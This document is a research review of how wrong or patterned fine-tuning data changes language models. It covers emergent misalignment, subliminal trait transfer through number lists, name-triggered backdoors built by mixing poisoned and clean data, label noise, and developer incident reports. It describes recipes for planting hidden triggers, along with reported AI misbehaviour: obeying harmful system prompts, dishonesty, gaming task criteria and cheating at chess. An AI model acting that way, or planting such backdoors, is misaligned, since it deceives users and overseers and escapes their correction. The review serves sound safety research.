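| Wrong answers in training | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 50%, 25% or 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

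The rate of evil answers was zero for code at every noise rate. The paper prints the finance results again for health, so it provides no evidence about health. The percentages are consistent with about 40 answers per model, and if that is the sample size, a true rate of up to about 7% could still produce no evil answers.

The results within each subject were similar. When 10% of the answers in the fine-tuning data were wrong, 3% of the model's code answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. None of its finance, health or law answers were dangerous.

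One measure did fall sharply, the number of answers out of about 100 that the judge rated as excellent. These are the figures for obvious errors:

| Subject | Before fine-tuning | 10% wrong | 25% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24 | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Finance | 89 | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Health | 92 | 42 | 44 | 32 |
| Law | 78 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

Wrong answers probably didn't cause most of this drop, because raising the share of wrong answers from 10% to 50% barely changes the figures for finance and law. Fine-tuning on any answers in the dataset's style, even correct ones, may have been enough to cause it. This can't be checked from the paper's results, because they don't include a control model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct answers. The point labelled "100% correct" in the graphs is GPT-4o before fine-tuning.

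Many of the wrong answers gave reckless advice, so the errors shared a tendency and weren't random noise. If a dataset with 10% such answers caused no measurable misalignment, one with 1% scattered mistakes is even less likely to cause misalignment on general questions.

### Equal numbers of random and consistent errors

A direct test would train one model on random errors and another on the same number of consistent ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) came closest. It trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

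The largest of these models, with 86 million weights, solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. Some of this gap arises because random errors divide their probability among many wrong answers, which makes it easier for the right one to come first. To allow for this, Krestnikov compared the probability of the right solution with the total for all the possible wrong ones:

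$$s = \frac{p}{p + q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}$$

Here p is the probability of the right solution, q₁ to qₙ are the probabilities of the n possible wrong ones, and s is the right solution's share. If a model only copied the frequencies in its training data, s would be 50%. The measured share was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with consistent ones, and the share with consistent errors rose to 49.3% when the solutions compared had equal length. The model therefore gave the right solution modestly more probability than copying would when the errors were random, but not when they followed a consistent false rule. Models with up to 3 billion weights showed the same contrast.

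Liu and Jin's image classifiers also did much worse with consistent errors than with random ones at a noise rate of 50%. But both experiments measured accuracy on the training task, at a noise rate far above 1%. Nobody seems to have compared how equal numbers of random and consistent errors in fine-tuning data affect a language model's broad traits, such as honesty or refusals.

An experiment modelled on the company's data could compare consistent errors with random ones. It would use 100 questions about doses, with two wrong answers to each. In the consistent set, every answer recommends too high a dose. In the random set, the mistakes vary, with some doses too high, some too low and some for the wrong drug. The two sets should match in length and starting loss, so that neither changes the model more because its answers are more surprising. Adding each set to the same 9,900 correct examples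 gives two datasets. A third would have correct answers to all 10,000 questions, and a fourth would replace the 100 wrong answers with odd but harmless ones.

With ten runs per dataset and a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, the experiment could detect differences of about 3 points. It should test general questions, medical questions and unrelated questions phrased like the training data, and repeat all the tests with 300 and 1,000 errors. If only the overdose answers made the model worse outside medicine, the likely cause would be the shared direction of the errors. If both sets of wrong answers made it equally worse, wrong medical answers would be enough to cause the effect without a shared direction.

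## Data that looks random or harmless but carries a signal

Many training examples can share a pattern that a reader cannot see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned language models on lists of numbers and found that the models acquired preferences that none of the lists mentioned, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025), adds that code and written reasoning can pass on traits in the same way, including misalignment.

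### Number lists that pass on a preference

The standard experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers give a model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that makes it love wolves, for example. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
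4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about wolves.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 lists per teacher. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The effect was fragile. It peaked at LoRA rank 32, fell to 22.0% at rank 256 and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also mostly disappeared when the test left out the standard system prompt that the student had seen in training. For some animals, such as dolphins, there was no effect at all. Generating new lists changed the result much more than retraining with another seed did.

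The clean control for such an experiment is a student trained on a neutral teacher's output. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to counting or spelling. After training on those answers, a student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6%.

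In the same paper, number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess made students try to cheat in 58.3% of games. The untrained model did so in 10.9%, and control students in at most 7.3%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and its student answered in French for 23.5% of those prompts and for none with men's names. In both experiments, however, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which contain much more information than the numbers alone.

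A student may acquire the teacher's topic without its attitude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. Students named cats as the animal they loved 42% of the time after training on the cat lover's numbers and 39% after training on the cat hater's, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which 65% named as their favourite after training with a teacher that loved it and 3% after training with one that hated it.

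### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved a theorem that helps to explain why. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher and learns from the teacher's outputs moves in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

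We can see the reason in a simple case with one output and one small training step. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J list how much the output for some prompt changes when each weight grows. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by J · Δ. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η(J · Δ)J, where η is the learning rate. The agreement between this step and the teacher's own change is

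$$\eta\,(J\cdot\Delta)\,J\cdot\Delta = \eta\,(J\cdot\Delta)^2 \ge 0$$

With two weights, Δ = (0.1, −0.2) and J = (5, 1), the outputs differ by 0.3, and the student moves by η × (1.5, 0.3). The second weight moves in the opposite direction to Δ, but the dot product of the student's move with Δ is still positive, at 0.09η. This is η times the square of the output difference, so it can't be negative for any prompt, including one about numbers. In a different model the same weights have different effects, so copying the teacher's numbers gives no such guarantee.

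The guarantee is weak even when the teacher and student share a starting model. It covers the direction of one small training step, but not how far the student moves towards the trait. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, so it doesn't apply when the trait comes from a system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for cases where the teacher's trait comes from a system prompt. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The student learns a similar vector because it helps predict the teacher's lists, and this vector also affects the student's answers about animals. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists almost stopped the trait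 from transferring. Adding the vector to a model with no special prompt was enough to produce lists that passed on the trait.

Transfer may not strictly require a shared starting model. Tang and colleagues tested small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did. When the same model served as teacher and student, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer between different models can therefore happen, but it is usually tiny, and the strongest cases came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

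### Why the lists are not random noise

The lists look random, but the same slightly altered model wrote all of them, so their effects on the student's weights have something in common. Blank and colleagues measured the gradients and found a small but consistent component along the steering vector.

Even a small shared component can greatly increase the total push when there are many examples. Under the earlier formula for adding up pushes, 10,000 equal-sized pushes with an average pairwise cosine similarity of only 0.01 produce a total about ten times as long as they would if they were unrelated.

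The signal is hard to find. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues could not detect the trait by giving the data to language model judges or by showing it to a model as examples in its prompt. Shuffling the numbers eliminated the effect. According to Amjith and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

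In some models the signal is simpler. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with an independent random draw, preserving only the frequencies of the first numbers in the teacher's lists. These artificial lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Although each number is drawn at random, all the lists share a bias in the frequencies, and this bias carries the trait.

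Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between animals and numbers comes from meaningful associations the model has learned, such as one between cats and the number nine. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer from teacher to student became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if the link depended on learned associations. This suggests that much of the link comes from accidental connections in the weights that teacher and student share.

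In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty, Aden-Ali and colleagues start from a model's outputs instead of its weights. They imagine a table of the log-probability of every reply to every prompt under every possible system prompt. About 10,000 dimensions capture most of the table's structure, so a system prompt can't change the replies to one kind of question fully independently of the others. On this account, number lists can contain information about the teacher's system prompt, and so about its answers to other questions.

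If human annotators wrote the company's 100 wrong answers, subliminal learning is unlikely, because no model with a hidden trait produced them. It becomes possible if a copy of the company's own starting model wrote some of the data. Even then, ordinary data may dilute the effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues report in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated the transfer by taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher, even though the other 75% still carried the signal.

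### Archaic bird names

Text can also carry a broad signal that is visible but looks harmless. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name bird species, using 208 now-obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), such as "Arctic Yager". According to Clarke and colleagues, the model adopted a 19th-century persona that extended well beyond birds. The effect was much weaker in an open model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

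This effect does not require a teacher model, because the pattern is in the names themselves. One outdated name among modern ones would look like a mistake, but a writer who uses only outdated names is probably from an earlier period. The result resembles emergent misalignment, except that every answer in the training data is harmless.

### Clean data that strengthens an effect

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a signal. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. Filtering left 5,000 "poisoned" lists with no German in them. Without the German instruction, the same model wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned new copies of the model and asked them ordinary questions, such as "Tell me a short story."

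A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists created a backdoor. The student then answered in German 72.0% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

The extra training that comes with more data doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took still produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones gave a German rate of at most 4.0%. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when all were clean or all were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. A second set of runs with 30% poisoned gave 36.7%, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

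The researchers found the same pattern in other settings:

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Effect without them | Effect with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers to Michael | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona for Michael | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Digits with a white patch read as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the bird-name version, requests from Michael received Audubon's outdated names, and requests from James or Alice received names from the same book that are still in use. Qwen3-8B, which had barely reacted to the outdated names alone, adopted the persona when Michael was asking. The language model that judged the answers was lenient. A human rater checked 220 answers from a Gemma model that the judge had counted as showing a persona, and found a coherent one in only 55.5%.

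The digit version used a small image classifier and no language. The poisoned examples were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom right corner, all labelled 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The test was whether the patch would make the classifier read those other digits as 7 too, though no training example labelled them 7. It rarely did until the training data also included clean digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate of these misreadings to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data matters.

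A further experiment on misalignment used poisoned examples in which an assistant gamed the criteria of small tasks, under a system prompt that openly asked it to. Developers use such prompts, called inoculation prompts, to stop bad behaviour from spreading to normal use. Qwen3-8B trained on 970 of these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary system prompt, it stayed at 4.5%, about the same as before training.

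### Which conditions the effect needs

The effect depends on the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every prompt in the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%. Clean data probably weakened the effect for Schrodi and colleagues because no such trigger separated the clean lists from the biased ones, so the clean lists only contradicted the biased ones.

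The clean data must also resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean lists, the rate of German was 0%. When they replaced only half, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. In the experiment with birds, the best clean data gave the modern names of the same species. But in the experiment with inoculation prompts, a common set of general instructions raised misalignment somewhat, to 9.7%, so the match need not always be close.

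Even random noise can serve as clean data. When random whole numbers replaced the clean replies, a Gemma model still answered Michael in German in 38–46% of cases, compared with 88–98% when the original model wrote the replies. Random numbers had no consistent effect on Qwen3-8B.

The number of poisoned examples matters as well as their share. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists, a little from 500 and a lot from 1,500. The minimum number needed seems to depend on the batch size, and the effect tended not to appear when a batch contained fewer than one poisoned list on average.

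The company's dataset has 100 wrong answers, and that many poisoned examples can be enough in a favourable case. When 100 of the 5,000 examples (2%) in bird-name datasets were poisoned, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in at least 39% of its answers to Michael. But a Gemma model trained on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples reached only 7.7%. To have a similar effect, the company's errors would need to share something that works like a trigger. For instance, all 100 might come from one supplier whose prompts share a template, while correct answers to similar questions come from elsewhere.

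The training method matters too. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, no student learned to answer in German. Blank and colleagues also concluded that subliminal learning requires an optimiser like Adam, but Tang and colleagues got it to work with plain gradient descent at a learning rate several hundred times higher, so the German runs may have trained too little. With full fine-tuning, all nine Gemma students learned to answer Michael in German, though six later stopped. This is evidence against the claim that LoRA causes the effect.

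Clarke and colleagues tested mainly two small models, on poisoned data they had built for the purpose. They controlled for the number of training steps at the two ends of the German curve but not in between. Most experiments used the name Michael, and they didn't test similar names. The effect didn't appear in one dataset. Risky financial advice made the student misaligned even without clean data, and adding clean data mostly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

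### A regression model of the effect

Every poisoned list contains both the number task and the name Michael, and the student can link German to either. If it links German to the task, the effect doesn't show in ordinary conversation, which contains no number task. Clean lists contain the task without any trace of German, so the name is the better explanation.

Clarke and colleagues turn this into a small regression model. Let θ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples. The student splits θ into a part b_task that it attributes to the task, a part b_trig that it attributes to the trigger, and a remainder that it fails to fit. It chooses the split that minimises

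$$n_p\,(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and n_c is the number of clean ones.
- q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
- a and c measure how strongly training resists a change in the response to the task and to the trigger. Both are in units of examples, so a = 50 resists as much as 50 extra examples that contain the task but not the trait.

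The model includes the assumption that a is much smaller than c, because the task fills the whole prompt and the trigger is a single name. A small change to the weights is therefore enough to link the trait to the task.

At the minimum, the three parts balance. The remainder times n_p, b_task times (a + q n_c), and b_trig times c are all equal. The remainder is therefore c/n_p times as large as b_trig, and b_task is c/(a + q n_c) times as large. The three parts add up to θ, so the share of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger, L = b_trig/θ, is

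$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Suppose a = 50, c = 1,500, n_p = 5,000 and q = 1. Without clean data, the two fractions are 0.3 and 30, so L = 1/31.3, or about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples, the second fraction falls to 0.015 and L rises to 0.76.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the name | Attributed to the task | Not fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
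| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The value 0.76 is close to the measured 72% only by coincidence. Clarke and colleagues chose a and c for illustration, and L is a share of the trait, not a percentage of German answers. But the formula reproduces the main results. Unrelated data (q = 0) leaves L at 0.03, and L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, so a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed.

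Measurements of the students' internal activity support the idea. The researchers recorded how the German instruction changes the original model's internal activity, then measured how far each student had moved in that direction. A student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists had moved 100 units for prompts containing the name Michael and 51 for prompts with other names, too little to change its answers. A student trained on the mixture had moved 600 units in that direction for prompts with Michael and hardly at all for the others.

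### What the regression model leaves unexplained

According to the formula, poisoned data alone can never raise L above a/(a + c), which is 0.03 here. Yet Gemma began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, and did so every time after 200,000. Qwen3-8B also learned without clean data, from 30,000 poisoned lists, when the researchers added the name only after the teacher had written the lists. The formula cannot represent when the name was added.

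The position of the peak doesn't fit well either. For a dataset of fixed size, the formula predicts a peak at 50% poisoned when q = 1, but in the German experiment it was at 30–35%. A peak at 30% would require a q of about 0.2, which seems low for clean lists that differ from the poisoned ones in little more than the user's name.

The formula also implies that more data of both kinds always strengthens the effect, but a related experiment did not show this. A misaligned teacher wrote number lists for Michael and normal ones for everyone else. With 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, 70% of the student's answers to Michael were misaligned. With 150,000 of each, 26% were, although the formula predicts that L rises from about 0.75 to 0.98 for the same a, c and q. The formula also leaves out batches and the choice of optimiser, both of which changed the results.

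## Errors in real datasets and released models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers corrupted good data on purpose. Real errors tend to fall on hard or ambiguous examples, and annotators who follow the same instructions often make the same mistake. Random flips may therefore do less damage than the same number of real errors.

### Errors that depend on the content

Zhu (2025), in *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, tested both kinds of error on models that sort texts by topic. To test random errors, Zhu replaced up to 70% of the labels in AG-News, a set of 108,000 news articles on four topics, with wrong ones. At 70%, BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10 points, although just 30% of the articles on each topic still had the right label and 23% had each of the three wrong ones.

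The content-dependent errors were in the topic labels of short news texts in Hausa and Yoruba, two African languages. Simple rules had assigned these labels, such as "Africa" for texts that named an African country or capital. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and training on them lowered accuracy by up to 35 points.

These results aren't directly comparable, because the Hausa set has only about 2,000 training texts. The dissertation also reports tests on larger English datasets, including AG-News, with labels generated by rules. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

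| Dataset | Rules alone | Model trained on the rules' labels | Model trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 63.8 | 85.7 | 92.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 71.0 | 83.4 | 93.2 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 60.8 | 66.8 | 96.7 |
| Yoruba news | 58.1 | 64.1 | 77.2 |
| Hausa news | 47.9 | 46.1 | 81.6 |

The AG-News rules scored 63.8%, so probably no more than about 36% of their labels were wrong. These errors lowered the model's score by 7 points, almost as much as random errors did at a rate of 70%. The English tests in the table used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The model still did far better than the AG-News rules, so it must have learned something more general from their labels. In Hausa, the model did slightly worse than the rules.

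Zhu explains the difference by looking at the loss on each training example when training stopped. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong label and one right label, the wrong one had the higher loss 96% of the time for AG-News with 70% random errors, 77% for Yoruba and 65% for Hausa. If loss were unrelated to whether a label was right, the figure would be 50%.

A random wrong label contradicts the labels of similar texts, so a model is slow to fit it. But if a rule puts every text that mentions Nigeria under "Africa", including football reports, the wrong labels are consistent, and the model can fit them all by learning the rule.

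This also affects how developers can detect the problem. They often stop training when accuracy peaks on held-out examples. Zhu found that this works with random errors, even if the held-out labels contain the same noise. It is unreliable with rule-made errors, because a model can score well by reproducing them. Four methods designed to handle noisy labels helped little, and the best improved BERT's accuracy by less than 4 points with random errors and less than 1.5 with rule-made ones. If the company's 100 wrong answers share a source, it can't find the problem by testing on a held-out part of its own dataset and needs a test set that someone has checked independently.

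Zhu's translation experiments suggest that quality can matter more than quantity in small datasets. Fine-tuning on 32 high-quality translations gave a better model than fine-tuning on 1,024 medium-quality ones. Noise did less harm in languages that were rare in the model's pretraining data.

### Correcting human errors in BIRD

People are less mechanical than labelling rules, so their errors may be less consistent than those in the Hausa data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested human errors directly in BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with queries in SQL, the standard database language.

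The researchers drew 600 training items at random. For each item, one researcher proposed any correction it needed and a second checked the result, and they repeated this until the check succeeded. Another researcher settled the two disagreements. They corrected 372 items (62%).

They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion weights, using RLVR with LoRA. They trained each model once on the original 600 items and once on the corrected ones. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its query returned the same result as the reference query. The test had 498 BIRD questions, 161 of which had already been corrected. Models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones.

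With 498 questions, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of questions alone. The smallest gap could therefore be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to have produced five gaps in the same direction. The losses are also large compared with those from artificial errors. In the paper's mathematics experiments, accuracy fell by 9.8 points when every reference answer was wrong, and here it fell by a similar amount with 62% wrong. The tasks, models and dataset sizes differ, so this is only weak evidence that real errors do more harm.

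One reason they might is that many errors in such datasets come from ambiguous questions. A model can misread a question the same way the annotator did, which makes the wrong query active noise. The reward correction that failed in the mathematics experiments didn't reliably help here either. Models trained with it on the original items still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on clean data.

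The experiment doesn't show whether the wrong queries taught the models mistakes or merely took the place of useful examples. Training on only the 228 items that needed no correction would distinguish between these explanations. If those models did as well as the ones trained on all 600 corrected items, the wrong queries must have actively harmed performance.

### How common errors are

BIRD is an extreme case, but carefully made datasets contain errors too. Zhu cites several audits that found errors in about 5% of the annotations in CoNLL-03, a widely used, professionally annotated set of news texts with names marked in them. Zhu also cites audits that found many imperfect reference translations in the test sets of WMT22, a translation competition.

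Reference answers in mathematics datasets can be incomplete. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* examined problems on which a model's usual answer differed from the reference. An AI check found that 9% of these problems had valid answers missing from the reference. The rate for the full dataset is probably lower, because a reference is more likely to be faulty when it differs from the model's usual answer.

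These rates depend on what reviewers count as an error, and researchers are more likely to audit a dataset they already suspect. Still, the company's rate of 1% would be unusually low. If its 100 wrong answers are only those a quick check found, the true number could be several hundred.

### Slips that changed a model

Developers sometimes publish accounts of odd behaviour that they traced to their training data. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic describes two such cases. In one, an early version of the model sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from an earlier Anthropic experiment. About 150,000 transcripts from that experiment had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that set up the fiction, and the model had learned to invent those instructions.

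The evidence for this cause is strong because the name could hardly have come from anywhere else. The behaviour also appeared mostly when a prompt used the experiment's unusual formatting or asked about animal welfare. The transcripts were highly patterned, and Anthropic believes their number and distinctive format contributed to the effect. Training on normal answers to the same prompts removed most of the behaviour. Anthropic also looked for wider effects and considers them very unlikely. For instance, later versions of the model behaved no worse when a prompt used the experiment's formatting.

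The second case involved missing data. Early versions of Opus 4 obeyed harmful system prompts, and one acting as a shopping assistant for illegal markets searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. The missing examples all taught the same lesson, so the gap was patterned rather than random noise. Anthropic doesn't think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to fix the problem, so we can't tell how much the omission mattered. Apollo Research, an outside tester, advised against releasing an early version, and Anthropic attributes Apollo's findings largely to the model's obedience to harmful system prompts.

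Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One answered in Russian even after researchers replaced the word "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne". A tool that describes a model's internal activity in words suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered. The researchers guessed that some fine-tuning examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* states that this data caused the behaviour. The evidence is stronger because the researchers predicted the flaw before finding it, rather than searching the data for anything odd, but confirming the cause would require training a model without those examples. The errors were consistent, since each paired an English prompt with an answer in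 another language.

A rarer fault in Opus 4.6 may be the closest match to ordinary wrong answers. The model would work out that the answer to a mathematics problem was 24 but repeatedly write 48. Anthropic's researchers suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong reference answers. *Answer Thrashing* reports the behaviour in about 0.01% of transcripts, and about 70% less often in the later Claude Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. If the suspicion is right, the errors didn't need to share a pattern, because each one affected only its own problem. That would fit the experiments in which models memorised wrong sums but still solved new ones.

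OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" to a faulty reward. ChatGPT used the word 175% more often after the release of GPT-5.1. Replies in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy reply, on average, as in other replies. OpenAI then compared answers to the same problems during training. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

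The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the words became more common by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI also found many examples with these words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and it describes how a model's own answers can carry a habit into later training this way. GPT-5.5 had the habit even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. The reward was a consistent error that no accuracy test would have caught. This is the best-documented of these cases because the evidence covers both the reward and the spread of the habit, but it lacks a comparison with a model trained without that reward.

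Data with no mistakes in it can also change a model in unwanted ways. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. In a simulated retail business, the new model didn't show the same dishonesty, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. This is closer to a controlled comparison than the other cases, although the two models probably differ in other ways.

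### Why harmless errors go unreported

Case reports can show that a slip can change a model, but not how often this happens. Nearly all these investigations began when a developer noticed odd behaviour and looked for the cause, and a slip with no visible effect doesn't prompt a search. Suppose a developer makes 200 slips in a year and four cause odd behaviour. Outsiders will hear of at most those four, and may conclude that small slips are usually dangerous even though 98% of them had no noticeable effect.

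The same selection effect makes patterned errors more likely to be reported. A developer can search the training data for goblins or Jones Foods, but if scattered wrong answers lower accuracy by 0.2 points, there is no odd behaviour to notice and no term to search for. The scarcity of reports about random errors is therefore only weak evidence that they are harmless.

Serious errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. The same error had already affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

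Academic research has a similar bias towards visible effects. Zhu's experiments with BERT first appeared at a workshop devoted to negative results. Developers could correct the bias by recording every error they discover, however they found it, and reporting what they measured afterwards. Anthropic published one of the few such measurements when it checked for wider effects of the leaked transcripts and found almost none.

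## Attempts to predict the effect of data before training

Developers noticed the slips described in the last section only after training, when a model had already begun to mention goblins or answer in Russian. Predicting such effects from the data would be cheaper and safer. Researchers have tried calculating the influence of single training examples, measuring how a model responds internally to a dataset before training on it, and having a language model read the dataset and predict the result.

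### The influence of a single example

Data attribution estimates how a model would have behaved if its training data had been different. Suppose that each training example i has a weight wᵢ, which multiplies its loss during training. At a weight of 1 the example counts as usual, and at 0 it is absent. Any measurement f of the trained model, such as its loss on a test question, then depends on all these weights. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, approximate this dependence by a straight line around the real dataset, where every weight is 1:

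$$f(w) \approx f(1, \ldots, 1) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1)$$

The derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ is the influence of example i. We predict the effect of deleting 100 examples by adding up their influences and reversing the sign of the total. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a model's output from its training set in this way.

The derivative is hard to compute because an example affects every later training step. The classic shortcut looks only at the end of training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the influence of a training example z on a test question z′ as

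$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇L(z′) is the gradient of the loss on the test question, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. The Hessian, H, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Deleting z from a training set of n examples changes the test loss by about I/n. Without H, the score is the similarity of the two gradients, which is one of Ren's three factors.

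A model with a single weight shows how the formula works. The model gives the same number for every question about a dose, and it learns from 100 labels, of which 99 are 5 mg and one is 15 mg. If the loss is half the squared error, the best answer is the average, 5.1, and H is 1. For a test question whose right answer is 4, the gradient is 5.1 − 4 = 1.1. For the wrong label, it is 5.1 − 15 = −9.9. The formula predicts that deleting the wrong label changes the test loss by 1.1 × (−9.9)/100 = −0.109. The true change after retraining is −0.105. The approximation gets worse as the change to the dataset gets larger. If ten of the 100 labels are 15 mg, the formula predicts a change of −1.8 from deleting all ten, but the true change is −1.5.

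### Where the approximation breaks

The classic formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that this is usually false for neural networks. Their loss is flat in some directions, so H has no inverse, and curves downwards in others. Developers also tend to stop training before it reaches a minimum. The standard fixes give H an inverse, but the formula then no longer estimates the effect of deleting an example and retraining. H also has 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it.

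Adding up the influences of individual examples can also fail to predict the effect of the whole group. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns that influence scores may miss redundancy. If 100 answers all recommend overdoses, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, because the model can learn the same behaviour from the other 99. Adding up the 100 tiny influences would then make the whole group look harmless. A sum also can't predict effects that need two kinds of data at once, as the German backdoor did.

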